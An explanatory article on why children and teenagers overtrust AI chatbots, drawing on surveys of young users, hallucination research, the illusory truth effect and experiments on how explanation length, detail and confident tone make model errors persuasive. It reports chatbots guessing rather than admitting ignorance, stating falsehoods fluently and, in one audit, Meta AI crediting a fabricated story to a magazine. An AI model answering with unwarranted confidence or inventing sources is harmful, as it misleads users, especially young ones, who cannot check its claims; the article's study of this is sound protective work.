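# Why fluent AI errors persuade, and how to convey uncertainty to young users

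## What overtrust is, and what young users meet today

AI chatbots answer typed questions in ordinary prose. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that composes answers word by word. Most answers are right, but the wrong ones usually come in the same confident, well-written sentences, so a reader who does not already know the subject has little way to tell them apart. Specialists call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. Overtrust is believing a system more than its accuracy warrants. One remedy is an uncertainty display, anything on the screen that conveys doubt about an answer, such as a phrase, a number, a bar or highlighted words. Many readers are children, and whether a display helps depends on who is reading it.

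In an invented example, a 13-year-old has to write a page about the iron footbridge in her town, and she asks a chatbot when it opened. The chatbot answers that the bridge opened on 14 May 1887, after two years of construction, and gave workers at the mill a direct route to the railway station. The details about the mill and the station are right, but the bridge actually opened in 1891. Nothing in the answer sets the date apart from the details around it, and the girl copies the date into her homework.

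If she believes the date more firmly than the chatbot's record on such questions justifies, she overtrusts it. Copying the date is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. Belief and behaviour don't always match. A student with doubts may copy the date anyway because the homework is due in ten minutes, and a student who believes everything comes to no harm if every answer that day happens to be right. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a right answer. Suppose the girl's teacher corrects the date, and because of that error she refuses to believe the same chatbot the next evening when it tells her that water expands as it freezes.

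### Ten answers, two error rates

Say she asks ten questions and gets seven right answers and three wrong ones. Her overreliance is the share of the three wrong answers that she accepts. Her underreliance is the share of the seven right answers that she rejects. A "good decision" in the table means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| What the student does | Overreliance | Underreliance | Good decisions |
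|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 7 of 10 |
| Rejects all three wrong answers and three right ones | 0 of 3 (0%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 7 of 10 |
| Rejects two wrong answers and one right one | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 8 of 10 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 3 (0%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 3 of 10 |

A student who accepts every answer and a student who rejects six both make seven good decisions, but the first needs help trusting the answers less and the second needs help trusting them more. The total number of good decisions doesn't show this difference. Counting only the errors that users catch is even worse, because a display that scared everyone into rejecting every answer would get a perfect score.

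### How a model comes to state a falsehood

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Spelling, grammar and a polite tone recur throughout that text, so the model learns them almost perfectly. A little-known person's birthday may appear once or never, and it can't be worked out from a pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that after this first stage of training, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means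 that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get capitals of countries wrong, because these appear so often. The opening date of a small-town footbridge is much more like a birthday, but the model has seen plenty of sentences about bridge openings and has learned that they contain a date.

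Later training corrects many of these errors, but the way developers score their models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If abstaining earned 75% credit, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also cites evidence that the people who rate answers during training often prefer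 confident, fluent ones to doubtful ones, and models tuned on those ratings learn to answer that way.

Theorists disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% but argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both positions imply that there are some questions a model cannot answer correctly, and for those the useful response is to express doubt.

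Chatbots may give more false information when they stop declining questions about the news. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, periodically tests chatbots with known false claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots in 2024 declined many questions about news and politics, and 18% of responses contained false information. A year later they answered every prompt, and 35% of responses did. By then, developers had also added web search, so the drop in refusals may not explain the whole rise.

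### Who is asking

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American 13- to 17-year-olds, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 57% had used chatbots to search for information and 54% for schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% did none of it that way. The most common school use was researching a topic (48%), followed by solving maths problems (43%).

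Two surveys from spring 2026 give higher figures, partly because they asked about more kinds of software. *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children's media, surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and 70% said they used AI tools for schoolwork. That count includes writing assistants such as Grammarly, so the rise from 54% to 70% overstates the growth in chatbot use. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Chatbots had been used by 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15, and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Across all ages, more children had seen the AI summaries that search engines place above their results (75%) than had used a chatbot, and a child can read these summaries without choosing to use AI.

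Newer figures vary with the question and the sample. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes one survey in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. In another, by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, 90% of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. None of the surveys included eight-year-olds. Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, but a designer who plans only for teenagers will miss a large part of the audience.

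For overtrust, how young people use AI answers matters more than how many of them ask for one. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, Common Sense Media found that 25% sometimes hand in an answer unchanged. This doesn't measure overreliance, because nobody recorded whether the answers were wrong. Another 35% get an answer and then fix or improve it from what they know, which works only if they know something about the subject. And 43% finish the assignment themselves and then ask the AI whether they got it right. A confident mistake by the chatbot could lead these students to abandon a correct answer.

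Many of these users only vaguely understand what they are consulting. Only 35% of the children in Common Sense Media's March survey correctly rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones, and only 10% were definite about it. The statement is blunt, because larger models do carry some usable information about how likely their own answers are to be right. But a child who thinks the chatbot has already sorted true from false has no reason to check its answers. Only 26% of the teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed in class how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

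### How often the answers are wrong

A model's error rate depends on the questions, and on simple ones it is now low. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions, such as counting objects in a picture, following an arrow or reversing a string of letters. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Individual people, working with pen and paper on a quarter of the same questions, scored about 91%. So it is not foolish for a student to trust one of these models on an easy question.

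Kelly and colleagues then tested consistency by grouping the questions into sets of four close variants. They counted a model as reliable on a set only if it answered all four questions correctly four times each, for sixteen right answers in all. By that standard the same five models averaged 86%. Because a single wrong answer fails a whole set, small error rates add up, so this figure does not mean that the models are wrong 14% of the time. When one of the dozen best models failed somewhere in a set, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and solved the other three every time. A student who tests a chatbot on a problem she can do therefore cannot safely assume that it will get the next problem on the sheet right, even if the two are very similar.

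These percentages do not apply directly to homework. The researchers kept only questions that at least one somewhat older model had failed, which probably makes the set harder for models than everyday easy questions. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a student who photographs a worksheet is more likely to get a wrong answer than one who types the questions. The weakest of the 18 models, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right only 69% of the time on a single try, close to the seven in ten in the table above. A school product built on a small, cheap model is therefore likely to have much higher error rates than those in the headlines.

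Wrong answers rarely included a hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably". An AI judge read the wrong answers and found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second AI judge found fewer, with the companies in the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not label the right answers for hedges, so it is unknown whether a hedge from any of these models is a sign of error.

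Chatbots are far less accurate when the question itself contains a mistake, as a confused student's question often does. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test, run with NewsGuard, of six popular chatbots with web access. Journalists asked 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. Half the questions were neutral, and the others assumed the false story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Under NPR's strict standard, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion, and a muddled answer counted as a failure. Google objected, fairly, that such questions are rare in normal use, so the result is not a general error rate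 of 25%.

One failure in the audit is directly relevant to display design. Meta AI repeated a fabricated story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and credited it to a French magazine that had never published it. The answer did warn that official confirmation was missing, but not until the sixth paragraph.

The chatbots still failed less often than ordinary search results, so sending a child back to a list of links is not a safe default. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and they are the form of AI that most children have encountered.

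### When errors become rare

The more accurate a chatbot is, the less likely users are to learn from experience that it makes errors. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, a student who asks twenty questions has a 54% chance of getting no wrong answers. If it is right 70% of the time, that chance is below 0.1%. Even if she gets a wrong answer, she may never find out, because a wrong date, like the one for the footbridge, looks like any other date. Checking takes time and almost never reveals an error, so a sensible person stops doing it. Neither Kelly and colleagues nor NPR measured whether users behave this way, but the incentive is clear enough that designers should assume they will.

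Rare errors also make a display harder to get right. If 97 of 100 answers are right, a student who accepts them all makes 97 good decisions, but her overreliance is 100% because she accepts every wrong answer. If a display leads her to reject two of the three wrong answers but also five of the right ones, her overreliance drops to 33% and her underreliance is only about 5%, yet she makes only 94 good decisions. Such a display is worthwhile only if catching the wrong answers matters more than casting doubt on right ones, or if "rejecting" an answer just means quickly checking the textbook. The display also needs calibration, a match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Otherwise, it will cast doubt on wrong answers no more often than on right ones.

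Few experiments on uncertainty displays, such as phrases, numbers and highlights, have tested anyone under 18. Results from adults are a fair first guess for a 17-year-old but a much weaker one for a nine-year-old.

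## Why easy and familiar statements feel true

The girl writing about the footbridge knows nothing that would confirm or rule out 14 May 1887, but she will still have an impression of whether the date is right. Psychologists have found two things that can make the date seem truer, although neither is evidence about the bridge. The first is repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer simply because they have met it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The second is processing fluency, which means how easy a piece of information feels to take in, whatever the cause. The two overlap because people read a sentence more easily the second time.

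### The standard experiment

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the first demonstration of the effect, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published in 1977. Participants rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, which were two weeks apart according to De keersmaecker (2019). Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and others were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", when it is a rodent). In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were ones the participants had already rated. They rated these repeated statements as truer with each session, and the ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

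Later experimenters usually separate the first reading from the rating. For *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 240 trivia statements on a separate group and kept the 128 that people were least sure about. The main participants first read 64 of these, half of them false, and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport, which made them read every statement without asking themselves whether it was true. They then rated 32 statements, half from the first list and half new, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). The researchers rotated which statements were old and which were new for each person, so a difference between the two could only come from the earlier reading. Old statements averaged 4.80, compared with 4.12 for new ones.

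The delay between the two phases can be a few minutes of unrelated puzzles or several weeks. In *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) list rumours, product claims, fake news and health information among the material that has produced the effect in this kind of experiment. Even professional fact-checkers show it. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, 85% of participants gave statements they had seen before a higher average rating than new ones, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

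### Ease without repetition

If ease is what matters, a statement should also seem truer when its colour makes it easier to read. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students called the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearly visible ones more often. The difference was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, but Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

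This conclusion has held up less well than the repetition effect. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies based on a 2008 experiment in which a sudden switch from faint to clear text had raised judged truth. Participants read the clear statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier, but neither the contrast nor the sudden switch changed how true the statements seemed. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their data with the published experiments, the contrast effect looked less robust than researchers had thought. An earlier experiment had also found that people believe trivia more when it is worded concretely rather than abstractly. Henderson repeated it in a registered replication, with the plan fixed in advance, and the two effects were tiny (0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations) and statistically indistinguishable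 from zero.

A designer therefore can't count on pale grey type to make a doubtful answer feel doubtful. Hard-to-read type doesn't reliably make people think harder, either. In one well-known experiment, people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the font was difficult to read, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result.

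Feeling at ease may not make people more gullible in general. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024), researchers at Ohio State University gave 1,019 participants an easy or a hard task before asking them to identify misinformation. Some read about technology regulation in plain or pedantic language, and others named two or eight leaders of technology companies. Participants did find the easy tasks easier. Those who felt more ease also felt more capable of understanding current affairs, and those who felt more capable were better at telling true items from false ones. These last two links are correlations, so the experiment doesn't show that ease improved anyone's judgement. It does suggest that the ease of finishing a task, which may make people feel clever, has a different effect from the ease of reading a particular sentence, which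 may make that sentence feel right.

### Two explanations

According to the fluency account, people learn from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. A bridge has only one correct opening date but many possible wrong ones, so a date that is repeated often is more likely to be right. People also mostly tell each other things they believe. Trusting statements that are easy to process is therefore a sensible habit, but it fails when the ease has another cause, such as an advertiser repeating a slogan.

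If people learned from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) tested this. Participants first judged statements that were easy to classify, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and found out after each one whether they had been right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours, so the statements that were easier to read were false. Participants then judged obscure statements without feedback, and tended to call the faint ones true, the opposite of the usual result. In a further experiment, training with colours also reversed the effect of repetition, and participants judged statements they had seen before as less likely to be true than new ones. These results are hard to explain unless people interpret ease and can change that interpretation.

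Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found limits to the reversal. Participants were harder to retrain when repetition, rather than colour, marked the false statements. Training with colour also did not carry over to repeated statements, contrary to Unkelbach's finding. People therefore do not seem to treat all kinds of ease the same way. Perhaps one session cannot undo a lifetime in which familiar claims were mostly true.

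Unkelbach and Rom proposed the referential account in 2017. As Calio, Musch and Nadarevic summarise it, people judge a statement by how many matching references they have in memory and how well those references fit together. Concepts such as "student" and "teacher" already have strong links, while "sailor" and "secretary" don't. Before her homework, the girl had no link between the footbridge and 1887. Reading the answer creates one, so the parts of the sentence fit together when she sees the date again. The sentence also feels easier, but on this account the ease is a by-product of the fit. Unkelbach and Rom found the effect even with statements such as "A ma is bigger than an omp", an example that Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) cite in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. Nobody has prior knowledge about omps, so any link must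 come from the earlier reading.

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to change how easy a statement is to read without changing its links in memory, or the reverse. Colour contrast changes only ease of reading, so a dependable contrast effect would support the fluency account, and Aktepe and Heck's null result weakens it. The opposite test repeats the same concepts but relates them inconsistently. The repeated words should be easier to read, yet Udry and Barber argue that such statements gain no credibility, which favours the referential account. Many other findings fit both accounts, since both predict that a paraphrase will raise belief about as much as an exact repeat and that each further repetition will add less than the one before.

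Response times suggest that repetition makes statements feel true through several processes. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence to a threshold for "true" or "false". Among 75 participants, repetition shortened the time spent on steps outside the decision, such as reading. It also shifted the starting point towards "true" and made the evidence build up faster. In a second experiment, 81 participants read a question first and then judged a one-word answer. Repetition still made the question quicker to read and tilted people towards "true", but the faster build-up disappeared when the researchers modelled only the time spent on the answer, apparently because some of the evidence had built up while people were reading the question. A theory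 based only on easier reading would not explain the tilt towards "true".

The evidence that repetition makes statements feel true is far stronger than the evidence that clear print does. For someone designing a chatbot for pupils, a wrong date that recurs in a summary, a quiz and a revision sheet is therefore a bigger worry than the typeface. The look of the text would deserve as much attention as its content if every kind of ease counted equally.

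### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best overall estimate. It combines 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants, and puts the effect at g = 0.37 after correcting for bias, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The statistic g is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread. On a seven-point scale like the one Henderson and colleagues used, 0.37 is about half a point. If ratings are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen repeated statement will be rated higher than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. One earlier encounter therefore changes some close judgements but leaves most unchanged.

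Ye and colleagues found signs that the published studies exaggerate the effect. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and fewer small studies than expected found no effect, which suggests that some were never published. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant result. The figure of 0.37 is corrected for this publication bias, though the correction is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. Even so, the unpublished results would have to be very unusual to eliminate the effect. Ye and colleagues also had to estimate many missing standard deviations and correlations, and the result ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they did so. Most studies lacked a plan registered in advance, but studies with a low risk of bias did not show significantly smaller effects.

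The effect's size varied more than anything else across conditions, largely with how participants first encountered the statement.

| Condition in the study | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants only read or heard the statement | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| They did a task unrelated to truth, such as sorting by topic | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| They judged whether it was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
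| Nothing indicated whether it was true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Something indicated that it was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines in social media format | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |

These rows come from different studies, which also differed in other ways, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide to what matters. The effect may be smaller for headlines because people are warier of social media, or because researchers chose less ambiguous items. Statements shown for more than five seconds at first exposure produced a somewhat larger effect, but that finding weakened when Ye and colleagues changed their assumptions about the missing data.

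Repetition made statements seem truer whether they were true or false, spoken or written, and presented online or in a laboratory, with no detectable difference in the size of the effect. Paraphrases had at least as large an effect as exact repeats, although only 16 of the 366 results involved a paraphrase. A chatbot that rewords its mistake in a follow-up answer therefore probably makes the mistake more believable, as an exact repeat would.

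Experimenters have observed the effect in people aged from 5 to 80, so it is reasonable to expect it in a classroom of 11- to 14-year-olds. Its size there is less certain because Henderson and colleagues, Hassan and Barber, and Bell and colleagues all tested adults.

### Where the effect weakens

Knowing the right answer protects people less than one might expect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues checked what participants knew, partly with a test after the experiment. Repetition raised participants' truth ratings even for false statements they could have corrected. Fazio and colleagues call this knowledge neglect, meaning that people have the relevant fact in memory but judge the sentence by how easy it is to process. One false statement used in this line of research is "The fastest land animal is the leopard." Similarly, a student who learned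 the bridge's real date last term might still accept 1887.

The effect also occurs in people with strong opinions. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed climate claims to Americans who accepted climate science, then had them rate a mixture of old and new claims 15 minutes later. One earlier reading made the sceptical claims seem truer by about half a point on a six-point scale. Prior belief had a larger effect than repetition, as participants rated new claims on the scientists' side 0.7 to 0.85 points above new sceptical ones. They also mostly continued to doubt the sceptical claims they had already read.

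The evidence conflicts on whether repetition makes absurd statements seem truer. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which it did so even for "The earth is a perfect square". Ye and colleagues, however, list extremely implausible statements among the cases where repetition did not reliably have this effect, along with headlines phrased as questions. Even if absurd statements are an exception, this matters little for chatbots, because their errors are typically plausible.

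People believe a statement more the more often they see it, but the effect of each further repetition shrinks quickly. Hassan and Barber showed adults trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked them a week later to rate the statements' truth from 1 to 6. In the second experiment, new statements averaged 3.64, those seen once 4.26, those seen 9 times 4.78, and those seen 27 times 4.87, so the first viewing accounted for half of the total rise. Both experiments were small, with 51 and 57 people in the final analysis, and used only true statements, though other studies give no reason to expect a different pattern for false ones.

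Repetition can also arouse suspicion. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, described by Hassan and Barber, a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme repeated the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty. More repetitions made the claim more believable, but they also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. A chatbot helping with homework has no obvious product to sell, so pupils may have less reason to be suspicious.

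The effect fades over weeks. Henderson and colleagues tested the same group of British adults immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, with different statements each time. The advantage of repeated statements over new ones shrank from 0.68 points to 0.39, then 0.27, then 0.14. Even after a month, 61% of participants showed the effect. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline, but they compared studies that differed in many other respects. An experiment that follows the same people over time is better evidence of how the effect changes. The decline also counts against an older theory that the effect grows as people forget where they read something and credit it to a better source.

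### What reduces it, and when

The best time to intervene appears to be when people first see a statement. Bell and colleagues gave 527 adults in an online panel 60 statements about invented products, each labelled as advertising, labelled as the result of a scientific study or left without a source. Participants only read the statements at first. A few minutes later, they rated them as truer than new ones, and the labels did not significantly change this effect. In a second experiment, 519 other adults judged the truth of each statement when they first saw it, and they did not later rate the old statements as truer than new ones.

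Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement mentally tag it as "true" or "false", and later rely on that tag instead of on how easy the statement is to read. In line with this, the advertising label had a small lasting effect when people judged the statements, but not when they only read them. Varying the share of advertising between 20% and 60% made no difference in either experiment, which counts against the idea that people keep a running estimate of how trustworthy their surroundings are.

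The protection doesn't last. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the effect was back after a week, and Ye and colleagues, drawing on similar studies, say it returns after about two days. People can also judge a statement wrongly. If the girl asks herself whether 1887 is right and decides that it sounds plausible, she will tag it as true in her memory. Active fact-checking weakened the effect in another experiment, but the benefit was clear only when participants knew enough to check. An "Is this right?" button beside each answer would therefore help most with subjects a pupil already partly knows, and least with obscure details such as the opening date of a small-town bridge.

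General warnings, which tell people that some statements will be false without saying which, have a weaker record. In the pooled data, the effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Warnings just before the rating made almost no difference (0.38 against 0.37). These results don't rule out some benefit. Ye and colleagues could not establish whether participants had been warned before the first reading for 162 of the 366 results, and in some studies participants were already judging truth at that stage, so a warning had little to add. One team, Jalbert and colleagues, found that an explicit warning before the first reading reduced the effect. According to Zajdler and Schnuerch, warnings about the effect itself weaken it but don't remove it. A permanent line under a chat window saying that AI can make mistakes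 is a general warning of this kind.

Signals attached to a particular statement work better. When something indicated at the first encounter that a statement was false, repetition slightly lowered belief in it on average (−0.18 in the table). Ye and colleagues also compared types of signal, though with very few results for each. Telling participants at the end of the exposure phase which statements were false reduced the effect by 1.12. Unreliable sources reduced it by 0.73, and phrases such as "it is unlikely that" by 0.57. Short labels made no reliable difference, perhaps because some were strongly worded and others weakly. A label saying that fact-checkers dispute a claim had little impact in one study, while a label saying simply "false" eliminated the effect.

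The result for phrases, which are the closest match to a chatbot's hedge, is encouraging, but it rests on only seven effect sizes. Hassan and Barber also cite an experiment in which the illusory truth effect persisted despite a doubtful qualifier. The 0.70 for signals of truth is another reason for caution, because it was higher than the figure for unmarked statements, although the difference did not hold in every check. A display that puts a green tick on a wrong answer may do more harm than no display.

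Some researchers have worried that warnings could backfire. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) told younger and older adults that certain consumer claims were false, repeating some of the warnings. The repetition at first helped older adults remember that the claims were false, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claims as true. The researchers' explanation was that each warning also repeats the claim, and the claim stays familiar after the memory of the warning fades.

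Later research has not supported the broader fear. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections can work without strengthening belief in the claims they repeat, and that the concern about backfire is "less warranted than previously feared". The original finding was also strongest in older adults, which makes it a poor guide to teenagers. But a warning can still wear off, and the short life of the mental tags suggests that many do. The reader is then no worse off than if she had never been warned, but she is left with a familiar claim and no memory of the doubt. A pupil who reads "probably 1887, but I'm not certain" and writes "1887" in her notes will see the date without the hedge when she reviews them before the test.

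## What in a model's prose makes its errors believable

Several things besides easy reading might persuade the girl that the chatbot is right about the footbridge opening in 1887. Its sentence surrounds the date with details about the mill and the station, it contains no "probably", and it comes from a program that has often been right before. If she asks for a summary, the chatbot will repeat the date in slightly different words. Nobody wants a chatbot that writes badly, but shortening an answer or adding a hedge is easy, so designers need to know which of these things persuade her.

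Many experiments show that machine-written text persuades adults, but they don't show why. In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues report three experiments with 4,829 participants in total. People who read a model's messages about policies such as a carbon tax changed their attitudes more than people who didn't. This comparison can't isolate which features of the messages persuaded them, and *Dissecting the persuasiveness of AI writing in climate change articles* notes that it remains unclear which features make model prose persuasive. Finding out requires an experiment that changes one feature and keeps the others the same. Few experimenters have done this, and where they report ages, their participants were adults.

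### Ease of reading

*Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* describes four experiments that compared messages by GPT-4o with messages by lay writers. The human messages were easier to read by objective measures, but readers found the model's messages easier to read, truer and more likeable. In the third experiment the researchers matched the messages for measured reading ease, and in the fourth they matched the arguments as well. Readers still preferred the model's messages on all three counts.

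So neither better arguments nor simpler text by the usual measures explains the advantage. The researchers suggest that predictability might. People constantly guess how a sentence will continue, and a language model writes by choosing likely continuations, so its text may match their guesses more often. This is plausible, but none of the four experiments varied predictability alone. The experiments also don't show that the feeling of ease made the messages seem true, since readers who liked a message may have rated it easier and truer for that reason. And because the messages were persuasive, finding that an argument "feels right" is different from believing a factual error such as a wrong date.

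Prose that is easy to read may also persuade indirectly, by making the writer seem intelligent. *From complexity to clarity* cites research in which people judged scientists more intelligent when their work used simple words such as "job" instead of "occupation".

### Why an old habit misfires

Treating ease of reading as a sign of truth can be sensible with human writing but mistaken with a chatbot's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of true texts and 40% of false texts read easily. Out of 100 true and 100 false texts, 110 read easily, and 70 of those are true. A reader who would otherwise give a text a 50% chance of being true should therefore raise that to 64% when it reads easily. This is Bayes' rule, which multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 1 by 0.70/0.40 to give 1.75 to 1.

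If 95% of a chatbot's true texts and 95% of its false ones read easily, the ratio is 1, so ease of reading carries no information and her belief should stay at 50%. But if she keeps her old habit, she multiplies her odds by 1.75 and ends up at 64%.

The habit also used to warn her about false texts. Of the original 200 texts, 90 were hard to read and only 30 of those were true, so such a text had a 33% chance of being true. Only ten of the chatbot's 200 texts are hard to read, so she rarely gets the warning, and it doesn't help her when she does, because half of those ten are true.

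If she knows that the chatbot is right seven times out of ten, she should be 70% confident in each answer until she has a better clue. The old habit raises her confidence to 80%. She then overtrusts right and wrong answers equally, by ten points, so the habit doesn't help her find the three wrong ones.

Nobody has measured how strong this habit is with chatbot text. The effects of clear type and concrete wording were small or absent in the experiments described earlier, so a rise of 14 points may be an overestimate. Unkelbach's participants unlearned the habit, but they received feedback throughout their training, which pupils using a chatbot seldom get.

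### Length and detail

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple choice, from high school to professional exam level, and others were trivia. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence (the probability it assigned internally to its answer), which participants never saw.

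The last two columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Answers that were right | Ranking by the model's own confidence | Ranking by participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (multiple choice) | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 (multiple choice) | 50% | 75% | 60% |
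| GPT-4o (trivia) | 63% | 78% | 59% |

Participants did only slightly better than guessing, although the models contained information that could have helped participants. They also trusted the multiple-choice answers much more than the answers' accuracy warranted. The accuracy figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models are also old. GPT-3.5 was already out of date when UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in January 2025. Better models make fewer errors, but that alone wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

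In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants trusted answers more when they came with a short explanation than with none, and more still when the explanation was long. The extra words raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and did not help people tell them apart. Participants ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which is no real difference.

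This experiment isolates the amount of explanation but not length itself, because longer explanations also contain more reasons. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied detail more precisely. Its 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI response and then judged again. The plainer responses had one citation and one key fact, and the more detailed ones had at least two of each, plus at least two statistics. The more detailed responses moved beliefs about 4 points further towards the AI's position and made people more likely to switch sides. In the factual task, though, the AI was always right, so the study doesn't show whether detail is as persuasive when it supports an error.

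Evidence from political persuasion suggests that added detail might make errors more believable. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes a study of nearly 77,000 British participants in which chatbots persuaded best by supplying large amounts of information, even when some of it was untrue. In the footbridge answer, the mill and the station have no bearing on the year, but they make the answer look well informed. Separating the effect of length from that of detail would require padding answers with empty words, which none of these researchers did.

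### Confident tone

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose at each step with all three models. In a third of the cases, participants saw only the phrase and the answer, which comes close to isolating tone. In the rest, the content could change along with the tone. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it argued that they might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A reader who lost faith in that answer may have been responding to the bad physics rather than the tone.

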